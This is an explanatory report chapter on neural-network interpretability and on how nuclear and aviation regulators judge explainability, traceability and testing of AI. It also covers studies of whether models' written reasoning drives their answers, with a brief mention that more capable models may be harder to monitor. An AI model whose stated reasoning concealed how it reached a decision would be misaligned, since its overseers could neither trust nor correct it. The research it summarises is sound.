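Engineers design an aeroplane part by part, and Dreyer and colleagues point out that each part has a known role. A developer specifies how a neural network learns but not what it learns. For most language models, the written goal of the first and longest stage of training fits on one line:

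loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the training text and p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize this loss. The formula contains nothing about pumps, so any ability the model has to handle a pump alarm comes from the text and from later training.

No one could review all of that text. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.84 billion documents (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Glancing at each document for one second would take 58 years. The team noticed that the collection contained too little mathematics and computer code only at the end of the main training run, when the model scored poorly on tests of both. In conventional engineering, a review against the requirements should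 reveal a missing function before anyone builds the product.

A trained network can also do things that nobody required. Dreyer and colleagues found that an image classifier used palm trees and carts as evidence that a picture showed an ox. For all 26 other kinds of object they checked, the classifier relied partly on irrelevant features or background, such as snow for a shovel or a child for a screwdriver. Similarly, a pump monitor might rely on the temperature of the river even though nobody asked it to. Because a network has no lines of code to compare with the requirements, a reviewer has to discover the unwanted behaviour first.

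No parameter in the pump autoencoder corresponds to a requirement either. But its training data consist of seven readings over about four hours, and a reviewer could plot them all in a morning and see, for instance, that the reactor never left full power. A large model trained only on well-documented plant data would keep some of this advantage. Training itself causes the loss of traceability, and broad data make that loss much harder to compensate for.

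### What suppliers keep to themselves

Few companies can afford to train the largest models. The main training run of Steerling-8B took Madsen and colleagues about 21 days on 320 graphics processors, and comparable open models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters generally cost far more to train. A plant operator or aircraft maker will therefore normally get one from a supplier, which decides how much to disclose.

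Often the customer can only send inputs to a model on the supplier's computers and receive its outputs. The customer can test the model this way but cannot examine its activations, and may know little about its training data. The supplier may also update the model, and a change that helps most customers could alter how it interprets one plant's alarms. The plant's earlier tests would then apply only to a version no longer in use.

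Other suppliers publish the parameters but little of the development record. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested four families of models with public parameters and notes that only OLMo 2 comes with copies saved during training. A reviewer can use these copies to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared and which data the model had processed by then, but has to guess if only the finished model is available.

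Secrecy does not depend on a model's size, since a vendor can refuse to disclose anything about a small pump detector, while anyone can download the large language model DeepSeek-V3. Buyers can also negotiate for terms such as a frozen version, advance notice of changes and a right to inspect the data. Size mainly affects their bargaining position, because an operator who dislikes a vendor's terms could probably train another pump detector but not another large language model.

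### Does readability fall as models grow?

If size made models harder to understand, the activations of larger models should be harder to read. Carmichael (2026) tested this in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, using language models with the usual design, the transformer. For each model, Carmichael trained a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict which tokens the model would get badly wrong.

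A probe that predicts a model's errors from its activations can look more successful than it is, because the model's output already shows how confident the model is. Carmichael controlled for this confidence, which removed an average of 60 percent of the probe's apparent success across 14 models. The remaining correlation measures how much information about errors the activations contain beyond what the output shows. Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as a collapse.

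| Model | Parameters | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.382 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.105 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.246 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.106 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.093 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.313 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.215 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.237 |

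Larger Llama models appear to be less readable, but size seems to have no effect in the Qwen models. Pythia gives the fairest comparison because its models share their training data and most of their training method. The correlation collapses at 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but not at 1 billion or 12 billion. Both models where it collapses have 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. No other Pythia size has either number, so Carmichael cannot tell whether the number of layers or the number of heads is responsible.

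Differences in training probably matter too, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same numbers of layers and heads, but only the Mistral model is readable. Carmichael also tested ten saved copies each of the 1-billion- and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models. Both had a readable signal early in training. The larger one later lost it while its predictions continued to improve, so better predictions did not require the loss of readability.

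Size may still have some effect. The two smallest Pythia models have correlations above 0.3, while all those with at least 1 billion parameters that avoided collapse have correlations between 0.208 and 0.246. The signal is also weak in practice, and being able to read it is far from understanding the model as an engineer would need to. When the probe and the confidence measure each flagged a fifth of the tokens from a small GPT-2 model, the probe but not the confidence measure flagged 14.9 percent of all errors, compared with 13.0 percent for random flagging.

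The evidence from image classifiers is also mixed. Dreyer and colleagues scored individual neurons for clarity and for how many unrelated things they responded to, and the scores agreed well with the judgements of more than 200 people. ResNet18, a narrow network, had more neurons that responded to unrelated things than larger ResNets did, perhaps because it had too few neurons for its features. The larger ResNet101 had more neurons that duplicated each other. Neurons in vision transformers, whose architecture resembles that of language models, were less clear than those in the ResNets. All these classifiers have far fewer than a billion parameters.

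Larger language models can also be easier to analyse with a given tool. *SAIF* (2025) reports that a small sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to separate overlapping features, found almost no interpretable features in a model with 2 billion parameters but worked well on models with 8 and 9 billion. A larger autoencoder also worked on the 2-billion-parameter model, so the first result was partly due to the autoencoder's size.

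Madsen and colleagues, who built interpretability into training, make the strongest claim that larger models can be easier to understand. Just before the output, their models divide the computation into contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. They trained versions with amounts of computation that differed by up to a thousandfold, and found that four measures of interpretability improved as computation increased. For example, larger models identified the named concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

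In the finished Steerling-8B, about 88 percent of the contributions to the output came through the concepts. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which an engineer cannot read as words, so the readable share is smaller. The company also designed both the model and the measures.

The main training run had another problem that did not appear in small trials. In the final third of the run, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information. The team attributes this to the training schedule, not the model's size, and changed the training afterwards. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a readable small model will stay readable when scaled up.

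### Larger models can explain themselves in words

Unlike the pump autoencoder, a large language model can write out its reasoning, which people can check. This helps only if the answer depends on the written steps, and Xin found that this dependence can increase as models grow.

Xin gave 25 models a puzzle in which four letters in four boxes swap places up to 24 times. The model writes down the arrangement after every swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model had used the written text. This happened 16 to 18 percent of the time in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100 percent of the time in those with 14 billion.

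Much of the difference reflects ability, since a model that cannot follow the swaps cannot follow an altered swap either. But when Xin counted only puzzles that the model had solved correctly up to the change, larger capable models still depended more on the written steps than smaller capable ones did.

Other studies found the opposite. Xin cites Lanham and colleagues, who found that larger models depended less on their written steps in many tasks, and Wang and colleagues, who found that more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. The findings may be compatible. No model in Xin's experiment could reliably handle four or more swaps without written steps, so the capable ones needed them. With only two swaps, the success rate without written steps rose from 9 percent in the smallest Qwen3 model to 58 percent in the largest, counting the versions with further training.

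A larger model may need its written steps for hard problems but not for easier ones. If it can diagnose a worn bearing without them, the reasons it writes may have no effect on the diagnosis, so whether they reflect how the model reached it has to be tested separately.

### The largest models

Size alone guarantees only that a model has more to check and costs more to train. Whether its activations are readable also depends on architecture and training, and the largest models are much bigger than any measured here. Carmichael tested nothing above 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues reached 70 billion, but they note that developers of still larger models seem to add layers more than width, so the overlap between features may not keep falling.

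Anyone with enough computing power could repeat Carmichael's test on DeepSeek-V3, because its parameters are public. If a supplier withholds a model's parameters, only the supplier can run the test, and a plant operator cannot find out whether the model would be unreadable even with access to them.

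## What nuclear regulators ask to see

For safety-related equipment, American nuclear rules require a documented design, tests with stated acceptance limits and an investigation when something goes seriously wrong. The rules do not require a plant to explain why a neural network gave a particular output, but all of the required items are harder to provide for a network that nobody understands. The NRC publishes guides that recommend ways of meeting the rules. Most of what nuclear regulators have published specifically on AI is research or discussion and is not binding.

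### The rules for safety-related software

The main requirement is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations (10 CFR 50), which sets 18 quality-assurance criteria. These cover software as well as pumps and valves, but do not mention AI. Criterion III requires engineers to correctly translate the design basis (the functions the equipment must perform and the limits it must stay within) into specifications, drawings and instructions. People other than the original designers must then check the design. If they check it by testing, they must use the most adverse design conditions. Later design changes need controls as strict as those applied to the original design. Under Criterion XVI, the plant's operator must find the cause of any significant failure of quality and prevent it from recurring.

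IEEE 7-4.3.2, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, adds criteria for computers in nuclear safety systems. It covers how developers write and verify the software and control its versions and the tools they build it with. The NRC endorses the standard, with some exceptions, in Regulatory Guide 1.152. A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way to satisfy the rules, so a plant may propose another but has to justify it. In practice, developers keep a record that links each requirement to a part of the design, the code that implements it and a test.

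The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that this standard may well apply to AI, or at least serve as a starting point, and they point to its requirements on software tools. A neural network's training program is such a tool, and it sets all the parameters that determine the network's behaviour.

Many monitoring systems fall outside these rules because they only give advice. But if a plant wants to use a monitor's output as evidence that safety-related equipment works, the NRC has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. The NRC is studying whether plants could monitor these valves instead of testing them every quarter, which would leave no quarterly test to catch a fault that the monitor missed.

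The limits of the NRC's authority came up at the same meeting when participants discussed monitoring equipment that is not safety-related. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), the agency is preparing for any application that uses monitoring to meet a regulatory requirement, especially periodic tests of pumps and valves.

### Where a trained network strains the rules

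To use the NRC staff's pump autoencoder in a safety-related system, which the staff do not propose, a plant would first need a design basis, for example that the monitor must detect a 5 percent seal failure within one minute. Engineers could write that requirement for the whole monitor, but they could not derive the network's 251,783 parameters from it. They would also have to justify the layer sizes, which the staff picked arbitrarily, and the alarm threshold, which the staff doubled because the first one was too sensitive. Those choices were reasonable in a research exercise, but neither follows from how large a seal failure the pump can tolerate.

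The seal requirement is also hard to trace, because parameters throughout the autoencoder contribute to the error that triggers an alarm. The record can link the requirement only to the whole network and its training data.

The plant would therefore have to rely more on testing. The pump monitor detected all 27 simulated faults in its main test, but at 95 percent confidence this only rules out a miss rate above about one in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one fault in a thousand, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a miss, using faults that resemble those in a real plant. They would also have trouble testing the worst case. They know which pressure is hardest on a pump casing, but cannot easily tell which combination of readings is most likely to make the network fail. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC conclude that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety for most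 AI systems, because the systems have too many internal states.

Changing the model may also require NRC approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can make some changes without asking the NRC first, but it has to ask if, for instance, a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety.

Engineers who correct ten lines of conventional code can examine those lines and retest whatever depends on them. Retraining the autoencoder could change every parameter, so the plant would probably have to repeat all the model's tests. The three regulators expect AI systems to need more frequent maintenance than other software because operating data gradually stop resembling the training data. A plant can freeze the model, but a frozen model may become less accurate as the pump ages.

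Safety systems usually have redundant channels, so one can fail without disabling the function. Installing the same network in every channel would protect against a broken computer, but not against a fault the network cannot detect, because every copy would miss it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Conventional software has the same weakness, and one remedy is to have separate teams write different programs.

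Separate development may help less with trained models. The NRC staff's detector and classifier both had trouble with the heat exchanger leak, apparently because it barely affected the seven readings they shared. The three regulators add that a common fault could affect several reactors if they all use the same AI system. At the May meeting, Steven Unikewicz of the reactor developer TerraPower said the company hopes to eventually monitor nine units from one location. A faulty model there could affect all nine.

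If the autoencoder missed a serious fault, the plant would have to find out why. Its engineers could show that the reconstruction error stayed below the threshold, but not why it did. They could add a sensor or lower the threshold and confirm that the monitor now detects this fault, but they would not know whether it would detect a similar one. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect the causes of AI failures to be hard to determine, because they consider it infeasible at present to interpret clearly how an AI system's output relates to its inputs.

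Some of these problems can be solved without an interpretable model. Freezing the model and keeping its data solves much of the change-control problem, and an independent safeguard, such as a low-flow alarm, protects against common-cause failure. Traceability and root-cause analysis are harder without understanding the network, unless the rest of the system makes the network's failures harmless.

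### The 2024 gap assessment

The Southwest Research Institute, a research contractor, examined whether the NRC's existing rules could accommodate AI. According to the NRC, the study covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. For each guide, the researchers asked whether AI could fall within its scope, whether it was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave reviewers enough help to evaluate AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

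| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does something AI could do |
| Special computations | Too little guidance for judging calculations made with AI |
| Tests before and at the start of operation | AI may need additional tests, for example of software malfunctions |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides protect people in the control room, though an autonomous plant might need to protect mainly equipment |
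| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work |
| Software for safety-related applications | Guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Unclear what operators should learn, and when AI should hand over control |

The category on periodic testing and monitoring contains the most guides. The conflict there is mostly about who does the work. The regulations are more flexible than the guides, because most regulations require that an action be completed without specifying that a person must perform it. The NRC concludes that its framework is generally sufficient for AI, although some areas may need clarification or more guidance.

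The study found two exceptions. The rules for modelling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, a material's resistance to cracking, call for models based on physics. They concern engineering calculations rather than monitoring, but they are perhaps the closest that US nuclear regulations come to requiring a model people can follow.

A framework that allows AI may not help a reviewer judge it. The institute found the guides on safety-related software adequate. A month earlier, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC had warned that many existing methods of verifying software may be unable to quantify all the errors in an AI system. Both judgements can be right, because the guides describe what evidence developers should produce, but that evidence is difficult to produce for a neural network.

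The institute suggested writing new general guides instead of inserting AI into dozens of old ones. It proposed that they cover data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and documentation of computations and predictions. It did not include explainability. A fail-safe design would recognise inputs very different from the training data, flag abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* also records a suggestion for a pilot programme to help evaluate AI computations.

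An NRC working group then considered nine ways to proceed. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the group's preferred options included a desk guide for staff, interim guidance and a universal regulatory guide on AI. The group was less keen on writing new regulations, relying on professional societies' AI standards or changing nothing. The NRC therefore seems unlikely to make explainability a legal requirement soon. But Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete, and recommends that they share drafts and meet before the formal submission.

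### What NRC staff have said about explainability

Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Dennis described the NRC's regulations as flexible but explainability as more nuanced. The agency was still working out what an applicant would have to show to prove an AI system safe and secure enough.

By May 2026, the NRC's research on monitoring included explainability. Iyengar lists it, along with reliability and levels of autonomy, as a topic in a possible framework for judging the use of machine learning to monitor passive components (parts such as pipes that work without moving). The framework is still in development and does not yet specify how much explanation an applicant would need to provide.

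Iyengar also describes a method for deciding how closely to examine any monitoring system, based on four factors: how much the equipment matters to safety; whether the monitor describes, diagnoses or predicts; what would happen if the monitor failed; and whether its technology is proven. A new kind of neural network that diagnoses faults in an emergency cooling pump would presumably get a close review, while a fixed temperature limit on an unimportant fan would get very little review. Explainability is not one of the four factors, though an opaque model might count as less proven.

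Suppliers and laboratories already offer explanations for diagnoses. In slides published with Iyengar's, Jacob Farber of Idaho National Laboratory presents software that ranks possible root causes and gives the evidence for each. The company Metroscope proposes an explainable list of maintenance actions, ranked by confidence in the diagnosis and by consequence. A list of evidence may help an engineer investigate a fault even if it doesn't reflect the model's computation, so a reviewer would need to know whether the supplier is promising helpful evidence or an accurate account of that computation.

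### The three-country principles

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that their 2024 paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of them accepts a use of AI, the other two may still want their own assessment. But the paper gives a fair idea of what their reviewers are likely to ask.

The three regulators start from the engineering principle that a technology should be as simple as its task allows, so that people can analyse how it might fail. They add that AI would sometimes complicate a straightforward system for no good reason. A plant that does use AI may be able to pair it with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm. For example, if a model recommended maintenance dates, a short conventional program could reject any date beyond an approved limit. A reviewer could check that program completely without understanding the model.

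They apply this thinking to a hypothetical AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. No standard covers such a system, so the plant would identify the closest existing standards, including those for control rooms and safety software. It would then list the gaps and manage the remaining risk with either AI techniques or conventional equipment.

The regulators know of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. Safety cases often rely on such probabilities, so the regulators suggest deriving confidence from the design of the whole system instead. But if a safety case claims that another component will contain the AI's failures, the people who write it still need to know what those failures could look like and how they might spread, which is different from having an explanation of each alarm.

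The paper recommends dividing an AI system into small modules with defined functions, partly to make it easier to explain. In the NRC's pump monitor, for example, one network detects a fault and another classifies it. If the monitor reports a seal failure when the pump has a different problem, an engineer can check whether the detector or the classifier went wrong. The regulators warn that a single large model may be difficult to question or diagnose.

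Some uses may be impossible to justify. The regulators expect plants to find it very hard to defend AI whose failure would have very serious consequences, although better verification methods might eventually change this. They are less concerned about a robot that works inside a glove box, a sealed container for radioactive material, because the benefit of exposing workers to less radiation may far outweigh the small risk of damage.

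### British research and the 2026 sandbox

British regulation sets broad goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them. ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against its *Safety Assessment Principles* (the 2024 three-country paper lists the revised 2014 edition). For computer systems important to safety, they look for evidence of production excellence, meaning that the developers followed good practice at every stage, and for independent confidence-building measures, which are checks by people outside the development team.

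ONR commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to study how AI could fit into this approach. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) says that hazard analysis of current AI is very difficult because developers generally do not specify the behaviour they expect and because the AI's decision-making is opaque. To analyse what happens when a component does the wrong thing, an analyst needs to know what it should do. Adelard therefore recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before turning to the AI component.

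Adelard also considers models that continue to learn during operation. A plant's operator would have to show that every possible change in such a model's behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. The report mostly assumes that training ends before the model enters service, so that a reviewer has a fixed model to examine, though it may still be opaque.

Many published lists of AI principles include explainability, but Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) points out that there is little discussion of how to apply it to a real system. For example, the consultants ask whether a model's written chain of thought shows the reasons for its decision or only provides a kind of traceability. They propose turning each principle into specific claims and working out what evidence would support them. For the pump monitor, one claim might be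 that the readings named in an alarm are the ones that caused it, which engineers could test by changing those readings. Adelard warns that a system can satisfy all the principles and still be unsafe. Participants in an international exercise run by the Nuclear Energy Agency also found explainability alone insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

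In the route map, the risk of using an AI system depends partly on whether anyone would notice its failures:

| Effect of a failure on safety functions | Failures detectable | Failures undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low risk | Low risk |
| Minor | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Significant | Medium risk | High risk |

Adelard counts a failure as undetectable if the output is plausible but wrong, or if only a long expert analysis would reveal the mistake. A faithful explanation could make some of these failures detectable. The explanation of the July pump alarm made failure harder to detect because it concealed the model's dependence on river temperature. The ratings are relative, and Adelard leaves out how often failures occur because that may be hard to estimate.

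In 2024, American companies asked the NRC to consider regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and industry work through a proposed technology together before it is used more widely. ONR had already tried one in 2023, and it published the findings of a second in May 2026. In the second, more than 20 people from ten organisations spent seven months discussing two ways of using AI to interpret images and video, drawing on four examples from the nuclear industry. The participants included Rolls-Royce Submarines and Sellafield, as well as other regulators.

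ONR concludes that Britain's focus on outcomes is well suited to AI, and that the safety of a particular application depends on its design and implementation. These conclusions rest on workshop discussions, and ONR states that they are not a formal regulatory position. A separate team would decide on any real application. ONR says the main areas of learning are the skills needed to assess AI, the right kinds of assurance, and the place of AI in existing safety cases.

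### A mock application and its review

An exercise by Argonne National Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC gives the most concrete picture of an American review. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how Argonne prepared a mock application and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it.

The application concerned a system that purifies liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. Argonne has such a system in a test facility, and the team treated it as significant to safety. The proposed monitor compares sensor readings with a physical model of the equipment and ranks the likely faults, including sensor faults. It is much easier to follow than a large neural network, so the exercise did not test how reviewers would handle an opaque model.

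The first step of the evaluation was to decide whether the application's safety analysis report was ready for review. Sandia used a scale with four levels, from a published model for describing how trustworthy an AI system is:

| Aspect | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence; tests on a broad benchmark | Medium confidence; tests on the specific task | High confidence; tests with end users and strong estimates of uncertainty |
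| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration, with results given to users | Tests run continuously |
| Transparency | Black box | Coarse mental model | Useful mental model | Accurate mental model |
| Security and safety | Unknown | Awareness of weaknesses; basic safeguards | Measured weaknesses; broad safeguards | High confidence in the system's integrity |
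| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Intuitive; adapts to the user and task |

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works. Someone who knows that the pump autoencoder raises an alarm when it reconstructs readings badly has at least a coarse mental model of it. The transparency scale treats understanding as a matter of degree, which is more realistic than dividing models into transparent and black-box. But it does not specify who must have the mental model or how a reviewer would check its accuracy. An operator could have a useful mental model that would not satisfy an accident investigator. The prediction test for faithfulness could be adapted to check whether a mental model is accurate.

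In the second step, reviewers evaluated the system's safety under the same five headings. Under transparency, they asked whether the model is correct. That question is a slightly odd fit, because a model can be correct without anyone understanding it. For example, the technician who opened the pump in July found that the alarm was right but still misunderstood how the model worked.

The reviewers then asked Argonne for more information. They wanted to know how the developers had divided the data between training, tuning and testing, how well the monitor performed on the test data, and how the developers had verified the parts based on physics. They also asked how accuracy varied with each input and what would happen if a sensor became faulty and the monitor had to work without it.

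Most of the questions were about using the monitor in a plant. Reviewers asked what performance would be good enough for deployment, how to set the detection threshold, how to check the uncertainty estimates and how to decide when to recalibrate the monitor. They also asked how its results would fit into normal maintenance procedures. They asked for the logic by which the monitor decides that a sensor is faulty, which was the closest they came to requesting an explanation.

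A reviewer asking the same questions could find two weaknesses in the NRC staff's pump monitor without looking inside either network. First, the staff could describe their data and test results, but they would struggle to justify their alarm threshold. Second, Argonne's reviewers also asked how to set the prior probabilities, meaning how likely each fault is before the monitor has seen any evidence. The pump classifier learned from 500 examples of each fault, which in effect treats all six as equally common, but in a real plant seals might fail far more often than pumps run away.

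Vilim and colleagues suggest using the four-level scale as a checklist before formal reviews, so that applicants know the criteria in advance. They expected to publish a full report in early 2026 and presented a draft on 12 March, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The agency held another workshop on 15 September, which covered progress on regulatory and technical questions and the NRC's own use of AI, according to its *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI.

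The scale does not specify how accurate a monitor must be. Vilim and colleagues want future work to derive that requirement from the monitor's effect on the safety of the whole system, and they warn that the best-performing model may not produce the safest system. For instance, a pump monitor that detected slightly smaller seal leaks could make a plant less safe if it also raised so many false alarms that operators began to ignore it.

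## What aviation authorities ask to see

Aviation authorities already base a system's required reliability on the harm its failure could do to the whole aircraft, as Vilim and colleagues want for nuclear monitors. For software, they turn that requirement into rules about how developers work, some of which developers of trained models cannot follow. EASA has written the most detailed substitute, which is not yet binding and includes 19 objectives on explainability.

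### From the severity of a failure to tested code

Engineers begin by listing the ways in which each aircraft function could fail and ranking the outcomes, called failure conditions, by severity. For large aeroplanes, European and American authorities use this scale:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
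| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | no limit | E |

Engineers can estimate how likely hardware is to fail from the failure rates of its parts. A software error is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the right inputs occur, so authorities do not ask for a failure rate. They assign software a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to, and they expect more evidence at higher levels. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, lists that evidence, with 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D.

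For a low oil pressure warning, developers might write a requirement that the warning appear if pressure is below the limit and the engine is running, unless the system is in test mode. They then write code for the requirement, derive tests from it and record the links between the requirement, code and tests, as nuclear developers do.

Next, they measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If no test ran a line, a requirement or a test may be missing, or the line may not belong there. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The oil warning's three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough.

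### Where a trained model breaks the chain

If a neural network used 20 readings to decide when to show the oil warning, developers could trace the requirement only to the network as a whole, as with the NRC staff's pump autoencoder.

A reviewer also learns very little from measuring coverage. A network of this kind does the same calculations in the same order on every input, so a single window of readings would run practically every line of its code. The tests could reach full coverage without revealing that the network depends on, say, the outside temperature. In hand-written code, that dependence would need a line of its own, which a reviewer would probably question.

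*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another conflict, over the order of work. DO-178C and ARP4754A, its counterpart for whole aircraft systems, expect developers to finish and document one phase before starting the next, but machine-learning developers repeatedly train a model, examine its errors and change the data. The paper also cites a review that found no certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring in operation and design restrictions each satisfy only some of the objectives.

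### EASA's levels and what each user needs

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, dated March 2024, splits each of the agency's three main AI levels in two and describes a different expected need for explanation at each of the resulting six.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the user perceives | Improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
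| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Recommended diversion | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | Carries out set tasks towards the user's goal | Automatic configuration for landing | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B | Works with the user on a shared goal and can change the plan | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to settle differences over the plan |
| 3A | Acts alone unless the user overrides it | One person supervising several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
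| 3B | Acts alone, with no user | Fully autonomous flight | None |

The last column covers only what EASA calls operational explainability, which is for the people who use the system in their work. Developers, certification authorities and safety investigators need a more technical account of the model, which EASA calls development and post-operational explainability. EASA expects to require this account at every level, with the amount of detail depending mainly on how much harm a failure could do. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft would therefore remove only the need for explanations meant for the pilot.

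Maintenance engineers belong to both audiences because they use a monitor's output to decide what to repair and may later have to work out why the monitor missed a fault.

### Learning assurance

EASA proposes learning assurance for machine-learned components, which can't be traced from requirements to code as DO-178C expects. Developers carry out planned activities to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and handles new data. EASA still expects conventional requirements for the whole system and changes the method only for the part that learns.

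Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, developers define the conditions the model must handle, gather representative data, train the model and test it on separate data. In the second, they convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer and test that version, because the conversion can change the model's behaviour.

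One objective asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model could perform in service than in its tests. A simple bound from statistics, for a model that developers finished before testing, holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test cases. With 10,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. That might be small enough for maintenance advice, but it is far too large to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the conditions in service, so 10,000 flights from one mild summer would be weak evidence of performance in winter.

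EASA acknowledges that it still lacks methods for some objectives at the highest levels of criticality. Issue 2 therefore excludes machine learning from software at Levels A and B for now, and limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to Level D. If an aircraft maker adapted the NRC staff's pump monitor, the monitor's fault classifier could serve at Level C because it learned from labelled faults. The autoencoder learned from unlabelled readings, so it could serve only at Level D, where a failure would have minor effects at worst.

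EASA admits that learning assurance does not necessarily make a complex network transparent. If the network is still too opaque, EASA expects the applicant to reduce the remaining risk in another way, which could include a runtime guard.

### The 19 explainability objectives

EASA numbers its explainability objectives EXP-01 to EXP-19. It expects the first nine to apply at every level of AI. The other ten concern the end user, for whom EASA sees no need for special explanations below Level 1B.

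| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | Identify who besides end users needs explanations, what they need and which methods will provide it |
| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence in the output |
| EXP-05 to 07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits |
| EXP-08 and 09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour later |
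| EXP-10 | Determine how much explanation each output needs |
| EXP-11 and 12 | Make explanations clear, and relevant enough for the user to judge the output |
| EXP-13 and 14 | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 and 16 | Set the timing, and provide more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Prepare users to respond to the monitoring, and warn them of unsafe operating conditions |

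An applicant could meet many of these objectives without understanding the network. EXP-05, for example, calls for a check that the readings resemble those on which the developers have demonstrated the model's performance. EXP-09 calls for records that let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and an airborne system needs to store them in memory that survives a crash.

EXP-04 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a developer would have to show that diagnoses given 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. The pump classifier assigns a probability to each fault, but these probabilities add up to one even when the pump is healthy.

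Under EXP-02, explanations for developers and authorities should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal remaining bias and help to show that the model has no unintended behaviour. A network that relied on river temperature would be a good test of whether explanations can do the last two. But the methods EASA suggests under EXP-03, such as maps of the pixels that influenced an output, are mostly for networks that process images. EASA describes these methods as illustrative and expects research to provide better ones.

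EASA says the explanation given to end users should depend on the time available. If a system is about to lower the undercarriage, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a real-time explanation may be useless. EASA also counts what users learned about the system in training as a form of explainability, which it calls latent explainability, because it helps them interpret the system's behaviour without reading anything.

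The explanation for the July pump alarm would meet most of the objectives for end users, because it was clear, arrived on time and had about the right amount of detail for a technician. But it was also unfaithful, and EXP-17 is the objective most likely to exclude it. EASA states that objective in one sentence and, unlike with most of the others, suggests no way to meet it.

### One engine monitor, checked and unchecked

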